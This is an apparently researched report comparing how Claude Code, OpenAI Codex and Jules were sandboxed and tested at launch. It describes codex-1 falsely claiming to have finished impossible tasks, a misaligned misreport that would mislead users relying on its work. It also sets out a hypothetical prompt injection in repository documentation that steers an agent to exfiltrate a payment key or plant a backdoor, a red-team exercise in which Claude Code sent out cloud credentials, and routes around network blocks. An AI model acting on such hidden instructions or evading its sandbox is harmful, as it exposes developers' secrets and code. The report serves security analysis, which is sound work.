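# Coding agents released as research previews: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Jules

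## What were Claude Code, Codex and Jules, and what did their preview labels say?

Claude Code, Codex and Jules are coding agents, programs that give a language model a programming task and the tools to carry it out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google opened them to outside developers between late February and late May 2025, and each company labeled its product as unfinished. Anthropic and OpenAI used the phrase "research preview", while Google used "public beta". Neither phrase has a fixed legal or technical meaning, so users had to rely on each company's accompanying description to know what it meant.

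The three are useful to compare because they were released at almost the same time and did nearly the same job, but the companies differed in who could use them and in how much they published about the risks. OpenAI has called several products Codex. In this report, the name refers to the cloud agent released on 16 May 2025, not to the 2021 language model or to Codex CLI, a separate tool that OpenAI released a month earlier.

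### From completing code to carrying out a task

Programmers keep a project's files, and the record of past changes to them, in a repository. Each saved change is a commit, and a diff shows the lines a change adds and removes. Many teams keep their repositories on the website GitHub, where a programmer proposes a change to the shared version by opening a pull request. Colleagues can read the proposal as a diff before they merge or reject it, and this review is often the last point at which a person can stop bad code.

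Code completion, the older kind of AI help, works inside the editor. The programmer types half a line, the tool suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. No code runs until the programmer runs it. In *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, Korevec (2025) distinguishes Google's Jules from this kind of tool, calling it "not a code-completion sidekick" but an agent that reads the code and gets to work.

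OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes an example task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user had reported that one function gave a wrong answer when models were nested inside other models. An agent receives that report and a copy of the repository. It searches for the function, reads the code around it, edits a file and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still gives the right answers. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try another edit. OpenAI trained the model inside Codex to repeat this process until the tests pass, and a task typically took between one and thirty minutes.

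Jules had an extra step near the start, when it wrote a plan that the user could review and approve before any code changed, according to Google's guide *Getting started*. Claude Code worked in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and Anthropic promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step".

The loop makes an agent useful, but it also lets the user see less of the work as it happens. Someone using completion sees each suggestion as it appears, while someone who hands a task to Codex or Jules can leave and come back to a finished diff, after the agent has run any number of commands. The agent also uses tests to check its changes, so a bad fix can get through if the tests are weak.

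Running commands exposes agents to prompt injection, a danger that code completion mostly lacked. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation defined it as an attacker's attempt to override an assistant's instructions "by inserting malicious text". The text might be in a file or web page that the agent reads during a task, and the agent could act on it. One defence is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Codex and Jules worked in enclosed environments in their makers' clouds, while Claude Code ran on the developer's own machine.

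The companies published most of their information about such risks in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card reports a developer's safety tests of a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

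The usual measure of coding ability in 2025 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports on GitHub. The model gets the report and the code, and its fix counts if the project's tests pass afterwards. Companies ran the test differently. Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024), in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*, reported 51.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, using an agent that sampled hundreds of possible solutions and picked the best. OpenAI left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems. In May 2025 Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 80.2% when the model could make several attempts and a second model chose among them. Anthropic got both scores with a bare setup of two tools, a command line and a file editor, whereas the Claude Code documentation from about that time lists eleven. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model in a particular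 setup, which may differ from the product a customer installs. It also doesn't reflect what else the agent did while producing a working fix.

### The launches

Jules was the first of the three agents to be announced, but the last to open. On 11 December 2024, Basu Mallick and Korevec introduced it as "an experimental AI-powered code agent" that would use Gemini 2.0. It came from Google Labs, the company's home for early products, and handled Python and JavaScript coding tasks. Only "a select group of trusted testers" could use it, but Google said that other interested developers would get access in early 2025.

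Anthropic released Claude Code together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. Simon Willison's blog post about the release, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), has the same date. Anthropic's launch post, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, called the agent a "limited research preview" but didn't explain how it was limited. Claude Code could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and commit and push the result to GitHub. Anthropic reported that in early testing, Claude Code had finished tasks in a single pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

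Claude Code had no flat price at first. Developers paid $3 per million tokens the model read and $15 per million it wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's later documentation gave an average cost of $6 per developer per day, with daily costs below $12 for 90% of users. Although the preview was labelled "limited", by then a developer in a supported country needed only an account with active billing or a subscription to Anthropic's Max plan, which included the agent.

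Codex followed on 16 May 2025 as a "research preview". It ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model tuned for software engineering. OpenAI opened it worldwide to ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. It came at no additional cost for the first weeks, with usage limits and paid extras planned for later. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access on 3 June.

Jules entered public beta on 20 May, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google's changelog dates the launch to 19 May. It was free, had no waitlist, and was open to anyone wherever Google offered the Gemini model. TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI product releases, reported a limit of five free tasks a day. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), the company added computing power on 22 May to shorten queues at busy times, and by 30 May the limit was sixty tasks a day, with up to five running at once.

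### What the companies said the labels were for

Anthropic meant "research" fairly literally. Its stated goal was to learn how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve later models. The documentation said Anthropic wanted feedback on how people prefer to collaborate with an AI, which kinds of work benefit most, and how to make the agent better to use. It also listed problems Anthropic expected to fix in the following weeks, such as unreliable tool use and poor support for long-running commands. The description doesn't present the preview as a way to find out how the agent fails or how someone might misuse it, though bug reports presumably revealed some of that anyway.

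OpenAI called Codex a research preview "in line with our iterative deployment strategy", which refers to its practice of releasing systems in stages and adjusting them as it learns from their use. In the launch post, OpenAI did not specify what it hoped to learn from this stage, but it placed this explanation at the start of a passage on building safe and trustworthy agents. It also described the terminal logs and test results that users could use to check the agent's work, and called it "essential" to review all agent-written code manually before using it. OpenAI was the only one of the three companies to connect the label to safety. Later in the post, it also gave the preview status as the reason Codex could not yet accept images or take corrections in the middle of a task.

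Google explained its label least. Korevec wrote that agentic development was "shifting from prototype to product", a claim about the whole field that makes Jules sound closer to finished than a research preview would. Google also expected to introduce pricing after the beta. But the company did not describe Jules consistently. A copy of the getting-started guide from July 2025, two months into the beta, still describes Jules as "an experimental coding agent".

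None of the three launch posts gives a condition for removing the preview label, so a reader in May 2025 could not tell what safety or other results would turn a preview into a finished product.

At launch, the more tentative labels roughly matched the smaller groups of users. Google used the most confident wording and offered the most open access, but this pattern did not last. User numbers can't be compared exactly because none of the companies gave a headcount at launch. Google later reported in *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* that thousands of developers had brought tens of thousands of tasks to the beta, resulting in more than 140,000 publicly shared code improvements, not counting work in private repositories.

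OpenAI's figures suggest use on a much larger scale. *Codex is now generally available* (2025) reported that daily usage had grown more than tenfold since early August, and that the newer model GPT-5-Codex had processed over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. By then the Codex name also covered the terminal and editor tools, so an unknown share of that growth belongs to them. The cloud agent was still officially a research preview during this period, but the label did not visibly limit how many people used the product or how heavily they relied on it.

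### When the labels came off

Anthropic was the first to drop its preview label, taking it off Claude Code on 22 May 2025 at the Claude 4 launch event (Willison, *Live blog*, 2025). Jules left beta on 6 August, and the same day Google's *Jules is out of beta!* (2025) announced higher task limits for paying subscribers. Codex was the last of the three to lose its label.

| Agent | Label and start date | Label dropped | Time under the label | Reason the company gave |
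|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Limited research preview, 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | "Extensive positive feedback" |
| Jules | Public beta, 20 May 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 78 days | Better stability |
| Codex | Research preview, 16 May 2025 | 6 October 2025 | 143 days | Speed of adoption |

Kathy Korevec, the Google Labs product director who had announced the beta, gave the reason for Jules in remarks to TechCrunch that Dataconomy relayed. All three reasons concern popularity or polish. OpenAI released new controls for administrators along with general availability, including a way to delete cloud environments that held sensitive information, but it did not give them as the reason for the change. None of the companies cited a safety test that its agent had passed since launch.

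General availability did not cover every part of a product, either. On the day Claude Code left its preview, Anthropic released beta extensions for two code editors and a beta version that answers requests on GitHub.

Some product pages also kept the preview labels after the previews had ended. One copy of the Claude Code documentation still describes the agent as "in beta as a research preview", but names Claude Opus 4 as the default model, which Anthropic released on the day the preview ended. The page seems to have been only partly updated. A copy of Google's *FAQ* from 30 July 2026 still included the sentence "Jules is currently in Public Beta", almost a year after the beta had ended.

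Google announced on 29 October 2026 that it would close Jules and move its capabilities into Antigravity, an agent-based development platform it had launched in November 2025, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Users had until 11 November to finish their work, after which the service would be read-only until it ends on 31 December, according to ryanvale's *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手* (2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer forum that cites Google's notice. Hale (2026), in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, put its life at less than two years. When the beta ended in August 2025, Korevec had said that Jules was "going to be around for the long haul", but Google's farewell message returned to the language of December 2024 and called it "an experiment to learn" how such agents help developers.

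## What could each agent reach at launch?

An agent can leak or damage only what it can reach, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. For a coding agent, that means the files it can open, the network addresses it can contact and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) it can read or use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave their agents similar jobs but limited their reach in different ways.

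### Codex: a container without a network

OpenAI ran each Codex task in a temporary container, an enclosed space on a cloud server with its own files and programs. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with Codex, describes two phases. During setup, the container has network access, and Codex copies the user's repository from GitHub and installs its dependencies, the outside software packages the project needs to run. OpenAI then switches the network off before the model, codex-1, takes over and works on the task.

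When codex-1 finishes, it commits its changes inside the container, which changes nothing on GitHub. The user sees a diff, a log of the agent's actions, and a summary with citations that link to the files it changed and the terminal output it relied on. OpenAI said at launch that the user could then ask for revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes to their own computer.

Most projects can't run their tests until their dependencies are in place, and downloading those requires a network. Downloading them before the working phase let the agent run tests without internet access. However, codex-1 couldn't look up documentation or fetch a package that it discovered it needed halfway through. On 3 June, OpenAI began letting users turn on internet access for the working phase.

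Codex's setup phase is still vulnerable to a different kind of attack. A malicious package can run its own code during installation, while the network is on, without involving a language model. Any system that installs packages automatically has the same weakness.

It is harder to say which credentials codex-1 could read on launch day. Some projects need an access token just to download their private dependencies. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a later guide, distinguishes "secrets" from "environment variables". Only setup scripts can read secrets, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts. Environment variables remain for the whole task, so the agent can read any key a user enters as one.

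In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from the research preview, a member of OpenAI's user operations team explained that Codex now passed secrets through a short-lived file and deleted it after setup. Previously, Codex had kept them in an environment variable throughout the task. So early in the preview, codex-1 could probably read its users' secrets, although with the network off it had no direct way to send them anywhere. The token Codex used to download the repository seems to have been better protected, since a user in the thread complained that even the setup script could not access it.

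### Claude Code: the developer's own computer

Claude Code did not run in a sandbox by default, so it could access the developer's own files, programs and logins. OpenAI's addendum lists what might have gone wrong if Codex had worked this way, including accidentally destroying data and misconfiguring the user's device.

Anthropic relied mainly on asking permission. Claude Code could read files, list folders and search text without approval, but it needed approval to edit files or run terminal commands, also called shell commands. For either one, the developer could answer "Yes, don't ask again". For edits, that answer lasted until the session ended. For shell commands it was permanent, which looks odd for the more powerful tool, but it covered only that command in that project folder.

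Anthropic did not state whether Claude Code could read files outside the project folder without asking permission. A later version added an option to name additional working directories, which hints at a boundary. It would not have confined approved shell commands, because they run as ordinary programs on the developer's machine.

*Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code*, which the GitHub user transitive-bullshit extracted from version 0.2.9, gives more detail about the early permission system. To decide whether a new command matched one the developer had already allowed, Claude Code used a language model to reduce the command to its opening words. The model also had to flag any command that seemed to hide a second one, and the developer had to confirm flagged commands. Part of the permission system therefore relied on a model's judgement, which could be wrong or manipulated.

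Version 0.2.9 also blocked 17 commands, including web browsers and the command-line programs curl and wget, which fetch web content. According to the model's instructions, the ban was meant to limit prompt injection. This makes sense because hostile text often arrives from the web, and several of the banned programs can also send data out. But the ban applied only to specific program names and left the computer's network connection open, so a Python script or a project's own test suite could still contact a server.

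A developer could also turn the questions off with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a name meant to discourage casual use. DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code*, a news report on the launch, suggested using the option in a container without internet access. Claude Code wouldn't work with no internet access at all, because it had to reach the model on Anthropic's servers, so the container had to allow at least that connection.

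Anthropic offered a ready-made container of this kind, called the development container. Its firewall blocked all outbound connections except those to an allowlist of addresses, which included GitHub, Anthropic's own servers and the npm registry of JavaScript packages. Anthropic wrote that these protections allowed a developer to skip the permission prompts and leave the agent unattended.

Anthropic's *Development containers*, which appears to be a later version of the instructions, is more cautious. The firewall also lets out SSH connections, which programmers use to log in to other computers, and DNS queries, which look up the addresses of websites. Anthropic warns that when permissions are skipped, the container will not stop a malicious project from sending out anything inside it, including Claude Code's credentials. It recommends using the container only with trusted repositories, although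 untrusted code is the main reason a developer would want a container.

#### What existed in February 2025

A copy of Anthropic's *Manage permissions and security* saved on 25 May 2025 describes Claude Code's permission tiers, blocklist and development container. The copy dates from three months after the 24 February launch and three days after the preview ended, so it can't show what Anthropic shipped at launch.

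DevClass mentioned the manual approvals, the option to skip them, and settings that let chosen tools run without approval or made the agent ignore certain files. Version 0.2.9 had the blocklist and command matching, and it predates 0.2.21, the earliest version in Anthropic's changelog. All of these features were very likely part of the product at launch or within days of it. The development container cannot be firmly dated to before 25 May.

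According to the changelog, Anthropic added two features after launch: a switch to accept all file edits automatically, in version 0.2.47, and a tool for opening web pages, in version 0.2.53. The launch version was therefore more restricted than the one Anthropic documented in May. The documentation was out of date on one point, because it still listed curl as blocked in late May, although Anthropic had made it available to Claude in version 0.2.70.

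### Jules: an open connection and a plan

Google gave each Jules task a new virtual machine, a simulated computer on Google's servers. Jules copied the repository into it, installed the dependencies and worked there. Google's *Environment setup* describes the machine as short-lived, so damage the agent does to it lasts no longer than the task. Google could save a snapshot of the machine to speed up later tasks, but it took the snapshot after the user's setup script ran and before the agent started work.

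Jules resembles Codex in these respects, but it kept its internet connection while the model worked. Google states this in its FAQ, and tests from launch week showed the same. The Jules setup guide lists curl, which early versions of Claude Code would not run, among the machine's preinstalled programs.

In Google's launch post, Korevec wrote that "Jules doesn't need a sandbox". "Sandbox" here seems to mean a practice area with toy code, because the line appears under the words "Works on real codebases" and the next sentence is about Jules using the full context of an existing project. The line probably wasn't about security, since the same post promised a secure virtual machine, which is a kind of sandbox, and data that "stays isolated within the execution environment".

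The virtual machine kept Jules away from the developer's own computer, but it did not keep the machine's contents away from the internet. Many readers would take "isolated" to mean that it did.

The main human check on Jules was the user's review of the plan it wrote before starting work. But if the user didn't respond in time, Jules approved the plan automatically. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about tests in May 2025, put the delay at 30 seconds. Google later lengthened it to two minutes. Google advertised Jules as working in the background while the user did something else, so users could easily miss either deadline and let a plan go ahead unread.

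Rehberger also found that Jules seemed to have a main agent that wrote the plan and then handed the work to other agents, which had more tools and could run shell commands. He thought this was a good design in principle, because the plan could have listed every web address Jules would visit. But the main agent could already read files and open web pages before it showed the user a plan to approve.

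Google left much of the remaining protection to the user. Its FAQ advises users to treat the virtual machine as carefully as any public or shared computer and to keep keys and passwords out of the repository. Users could also choose in their GitHub settings which repositories Jules could access. The available copy of the FAQ is from July 2026, so the wording at launch may have been different.

### The three designs compared

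| | Codex | Claude Code | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container in OpenAI's cloud | The developer's computer, or an optional container | New virtual machine in Google's cloud |
| Files in reach | The repository and the environment the user set up | The project, and other files on the computer through approved commands | The repository and whatever setup adds |
| Network | On during setup, off while the model works | The computer's usual connection, with some commands blocked | On throughout |
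| Credentials in reach | Environment variables, and probably setup secrets early in the preview | Keys and logins stored on the computer | Any keys stored in the repository or added during setup |
| Human review | Diff and log after the task | Each command and edit, unless the developer has waived approval | Plan before the work, approved automatically after a delay, then a diff |

The table shows two kinds of protection. Codex's network block and the separate machines that Codex and Jules ran on limit what the agents can reach, whatever the model tries to do. Claude Code's permission prompts and Jules's plan work only if a person reads them and understands what they are agreeing to.

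### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic added a built-in sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why such a sandbox must restrict both file access and network connections.

At launch, Jules ran in a virtual machine that kept it away from the developer's other files but left it with an open network connection. It could therefore send out anything it was able to read, including the repository's source code, which may itself be valuable, and any keys stored alongside it.

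Conversely, an agent with a blocked network that can write to any file on the computer could still get around the block. Every computer has files that other programs run automatically, for example when someone opens a new terminal window. The agent could add commands to one of these files, and another program would later run them outside the agent's restrictions, with full network access. Anthropic warns in its later documentation that such an agent could tamper with system resources to regain network access.

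While codex-1 was in control, Codex had both kinds of limit. Claude Code, run in the ordinary way, had neither as a firm barrier.

Even the two together can leak data if the allowlist is too broad. Anthropic's network filter checks where traffic is going but not what it contains, and Anthropic cautions that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a connection to GitHub could be a connection to an attacker's repository. The development container allowed GitHub, and it would be hard to do much programming without it.

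### A hidden instruction in the repository

An imaginary case shows how these limits work. A small company keeps the code for its online shop on GitHub. A settings file in the repository contains the key to the company's payment service, which is a common mistake. An outside contributor has added a page of documentation and buried a sentence in it that tells any AI agent to send the key to an address the contributor controls. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the checkout page, and the agent opens the documentation to find out how the checkout works.

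None of the three designs kept the agent from reading the hidden sentence, because reading the repository was part of the job. The agents also took some legitimate instructions from repositories. Claude Code automatically loaded files named CLAUDE.md, where developers could record their conventions and usual commands. OpenAI told codex-1 that it must obey files named AGENTS.md when changing the code they covered, unless the user's instructions conflicted with them. Jules looked in similar files for hints on setting up its machine. An agent therefore couldn't ignore every instruction it found in a file, and had to work out which ones to trust.

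Codex may recognise the trick, since OpenAI trained codex-1 to ignore such instructions. If it doesn't, it reads the key and tries to send it, but the attempt fails because the container has no connection. A developer who checks the log should see the attempt. In its addendum, OpenAI lists the repository, its dependencies and the user's configured environment as the remaining routes for a prompt injection.

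With Claude Code, the outcome depends on the developer. The agent can open the settings file without asking. If it then tries to send the key with curl, the launch version blocks it. If it tries some other command, the developer sees a prompt and can decline. The prompt lets the developer prevent the harm, whereas Codex's log comes afterwards. But a developer who has already approved forty harmless prompts that morning may not read the next one carefully. Anthropic later called this "approval fatigue" and cited it as a reason for building a sandbox. The developer may also have permanently allowed a routine command, such as the one that runs the tests. That command executes whatever code the test files contain, including code the developer has never looked at.

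If the developer skips permissions, no prompt appears. The development container's firewall would block a connection to an unfamiliar address but would allow one to a GitHub account the contributor controls. Outside the container, the contributor could ask for more than the payment key, because the same computer may hold keys to the developer's other systems.

Approval gives no protection when the developer has also been deceived. InfoQ (2026) reported on an exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee who would have approved the action had asked for it, so only a limit on file or network access could have stopped it. The exercise took place well after launch, but it tests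 the launch design's assumption that the developer will recognise a dangerous request.

Jules can send the key out before the developer has seen anything. The main agent reads the documentation while preparing its plan, and it can already open web addresses, which is enough to pass data to whoever runs the website. If the agent leaves the sending to a later step, the developer may be able to spot it in the plan, but only by reading the plan before it is approved automatically. The virtual machine does protect the developer's computer and the company's other projects. A company that followed Google's advice and kept the key out of the repository would lose some source code at worst, unless it had supplied the key during setup.

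The hidden sentence could instead ask the agent to add a line to the checkout fix that makes the shop's own software send the key the next time a customer pays. Nothing leaves the container while Codex is working, and the tests may well pass. The line appears in the diff with the real fix. If the developer merges it, the shop's server runs it outside the sandbox, with a normal internet connection.

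No restriction on the agent's surroundings can keep harmful code from getting out in the diff, because the agent has to deliver the diff to the user. OpenAI's addendum lists harmful code changes, such as a backdoor (a concealed way into a system), as a possible result of a prompt injection. It says the network block prevents leaks and damage to remote systems. The remaining defences against a backdoor are the model's training and the person reading the diff.

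All three companies left responsibility for the agent's work with the user. OpenAI called manual review essential, Anthropic said users were responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them, and Google said users were responsible for the code they ran. Codex gave reviewers the most material, with a log and citations beside the diff. Claude Code showed each edit as it happened, which made a strange line easier to question unless the developer had turned off approval prompts for the session.

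Some changes are hard to judge even from a careful reading of the diff. Korevec's launch post lists "bumping dependency versions" among the jobs Jules could do. The diff for such an update may contain only a new version number, and it usually shows none of the code that the new version brings into the project, which can run to thousands of lines.

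## What did OpenAI's codex-1 system card addendum test?

The network block could not keep a backdoor out of the diff, so OpenAI also relied on codex-1 to ignore hidden instructions. OpenAI published an eight-page addendum with Codex on 16 May 2025, which reports that codex-1 ignored 98% of prompt injections in the company's tests. The addendum also covers requests for malware, coding mistakes and false claims to have finished a task. It ends with half a page on whether codex-1 was capable enough to trigger the stronger safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework.

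### Refusals in conversation

OpenAI first ran the tests it uses for its chat models. It didn't expect people to use codex-1, a programming model, as a general chatbot, but users could talk to it about their code, so it could still write something hateful or illegal. OpenAI compared codex-1 with its parent model, o3, in 13 categories of forbidden content and measured the share of answers that followed its rules. codex-1 matched o3 in seven categories and did slightly worse in six. Its lowest score was 0.96, for sexual exploitation and one type of personal data. On StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 0.97.

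These differences are too small to mean much without the number of prompts, which OpenAI didn't give. The tests also measure what a model writes in conversation, whereas a coding agent can do harm through the commands it runs. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it did not believe conversational tests reflected the real-world risk of a coding model.

### The four product risks

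The rest of the safety work dealt with four risks that OpenAI considered specific to Codex.

| Risk | Mitigations | Published test result |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for something harmful, such as malware | Safety training, network block, monitoring | Refused 0.97 of malware tasks in a synthetic set and 0.98 in an expert set |
| Codex makes a coding mistake | Network block, file sandbox, user review | None |
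| Codex falsely claims to have finished | Safety training, user review | Correct admissions of failure rose from 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Hidden text hijacks Codex (prompt injection) | Network block, file sandbox, safety training, user review | Ignored 0.98 of attacks |

The network block is listed as a protection against three of the four risks. The exception is false claims, because an agent can misreport its work without a connection. User review is also listed for three risks, but not for harmful tasks, where the reviewer is the person who asked for the harm. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on two protections outside the model, one of which depended on users paying attention.

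Coding mistakes are presumably the most common of these problems, but they are the only one the addendum doesn't score. OpenAI acknowledged that Codex could write buggy or insecure code, but most of its discussion concerns accidents during the task, such as sending a server so many requests that it looks like an attack. The container prevents those accidents but not security holes in the finished code, and a SWE-bench score wouldn't reveal such holes either.

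### Requests for malware

OpenAI's existing training taught its models to refuse some coding tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. For codex-1, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy on malware, then built a system to generate training examples, each combining a request with pieces of code and a simulated working environment. The model learned to refuse the most dangerous requests and to offer only background or defensive help with some others. OpenAI also wanted it not to refuse too many "dual-use" requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender.

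OpenAI measured codex-1's refusal rate on two sets of test cases. The rate was 0.97 on a large synthetic benchmark that included ambiguous and dual-use requests, and 0.98 on a smaller "golden set" written by the company's policy experts.

The addendum doesn't report how often codex-1 refused legitimate work. Without that figure, the refusal rate covers only half of what OpenAI was trying to achieve, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 1 but be useless to the people OpenAI said it wanted to protect, such as engineers working on the core of an operating system. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025 reported that o3, the parent model, complied with 0.84 of the harmless requests in a standard refusal test. It's also unclear how OpenAI scored codex-1 on ambiguous requests, for which a refusal may be the wrong answer.

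OpenAI also did not state whether it had kept the test cases separate from the training examples. If the same system generated both, codex-1 may have been tested on cases much like those it was trained on. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did specify that the data for the cybersecurity tests did not overlap with the training set.

OpenAI added two automated monitors for Codex, one to detect malware requests and the other to detect tasks that broke its rules in other ways. It published no detection rates for either. In the o3 card, OpenAI did report that a monitor for biological risks missed 4 of 309 unsafe conversations that its testers produced.

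The network block prevents a user from directing codex-1 to break into a website or flood it with traffic. But a user who gets past the refusals and monitors can still copy malware out of the container and run it somewhere else.

### Claiming to have finished

In early testing, OpenAI gave Codex extremely hard or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist, and Codex often claimed to have completed them. This is a serious fault in an agent that people leave to work alone, because a user may act on the false belief that a repair is in place.

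OpenAI did not explain the cause. One plausible explanation is that a model repeatedly rewarded for finishing tasks learns to produce something that looks finished.

To counter this, OpenAI altered real working environments and generated artificial ones to introduce faults, such as a missing key file or a container holding a different repository from the one the user had in mind. It then trained codex-1 in these environments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and a score strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it. OpenAI penalised the model when its results were inconsistent with its actions, and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits or uncertainty.

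Suppose a user asks codex-1 to repair a function in a billing file, but the file is missing. Codex-1 loses points if it reports that it repaired the function, because its record of actions contains no such edit, and gains points if it reports that it couldn't find the file.

Before this training, the model correctly admitted that it couldn't complete the task in 15% of OpenAI's synthetic test cases, and afterwards it did so in 85%. This is by far the largest improvement in the addendum, and it suggests that developers can train much of this dishonesty out of a model once they notice it. But codex-1 still failed to admit that it couldn't complete the task in about one case in seven. In its launch post from the same day, OpenAI wrote without qualification that the agent "explicitly communicates these issues" when it is uncertain or its tests fail.

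OpenAI set up every test case to go wrong, so neither 0.15 nor 0.85 is a rate for ordinary work. The cases also resembled the training, so they show how well codex-1 handled missing files and mismatched repositories, but they are weaker evidence about subtler false reports, such as claiming to have checked a result when it hadn't.

### Resisting hidden instructions

OpenAI trained codex-1 against prompt injection with the Instruction Hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the sources of its instructions and obey the higher one when they conflict. OpenAI reused training data from earlier models and added new examples from coding environments. It also built a test specifically for Codex, in which codex-1 ignored 98% of the attacks.

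The addendum describes two types of attack that use hidden text. In one, the attacker tries to make the agent abandon its task. In the other, the attacker tries to make it do something specific at a later step, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. These attacks are convenient for testing because a computer can easily check whether they worked. They can also reveal a general weakness, since a model that prints a word for an attacker might follow the attacker's other instructions too.

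Neither type attempts the harms OpenAI was worried about, which were leaking code, inserting a backdoor and deleting data. A real attacker would probably try harder to disguise the malicious request, for example as a routine part of the project's setup. A model could easily learn to ignore "HACKED!" and still follow a request like that. OpenAI gave the two types only as examples, so its test may have included harder ones, but readers can't tell.

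The addendum gives neither sample sizes nor error bars for any of its tests, so readers can't tell how precise the 0.98 is. If OpenAI ran 50 attacks and one succeeded, the score would be 0.98, and the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from less than 0.1% to about 11%. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%. In the o3 system card a month earlier, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals for its capability tests and pointed out that one category of its refusal test contained only 30 prompts.

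### What 98% means after fifty attacks

Even if 0.98 is exactly right, it describes a single attack, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attack has a 0.98 chance of failing and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

After 50 attacks, then, the attacker has about a 64% chance of having got through at least once. The chance is 18% after 10 attacks, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches 87% after 100. Because OpenAI rounded its scores to two decimal places, the true score on its test could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, which puts the chance after 50 attacks between 53% and 72%.

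The 64% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose 2% of attack texts always fool codex-1 and the other 98% never do. An attacker who plants one text in 50 places still has only a 2% chance of success, while one who writes 50 different texts has a 64% chance. An attacker who can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one might do better than 64%.

Most coding tasks contain no attack, so the typical user's risk on a given day is far below 64%. The calculation matters more to a company that runs thousands of tasks on code from outsiders, or to an attacker who doesn't care which of 50 targets is compromised. OpenAI has since published some results in this form. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and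 27.0% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The network block improves these odds in two ways. It reduces the number of attacks, because codex-1 can't open a web page that contains one. It also keeps an attack that gets past the model's safety training from leaking code or reaching a remote database, however cleverly the attack is written.

The block doesn't stop the model from putting a backdoor in the diff, so the reviewer has to catch it. OpenAI published no data on how well users review diffs. If, for illustration, reviewers caught nine out of ten malicious changes, each attack would have a 0.2% chance of getting past both the model and the reviewer, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent attacks got through would be about 10%.

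All of this applies only while the network is off, and from 3 June users could turn it on.

### Inheriting o3's safety assessment

The addendum's last half-page covers much larger dangers than a leaked payment key. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three kinds of ability at the time: helping to create biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems. It commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

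OpenAI published no new tests of these abilities for codex-1. It argued that its assessment of o3 still applied because the extra training had focused on coding style and safety, and because codex-1 performed similarly to o3, "e.g. on SWE-bench metrics". The Safety Advisory Group determined that codex-1 was below High in all three categories. The addendum doesn't list the evidence the group reviewed.

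#### The results codex-1 inherited

The o3 system card reports the tests missing from the codex-1 addendum. In biology, OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which is a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. But OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have crossed the High threshold. codex-1's rating below High in biology therefore relied on o3 results that were close to the threshold.

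To test hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of the high-school exercises, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI also had o3 plan and carry out whole attacks on two simulated computer networks. It couldn't complete either attack on its own, even with hints, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

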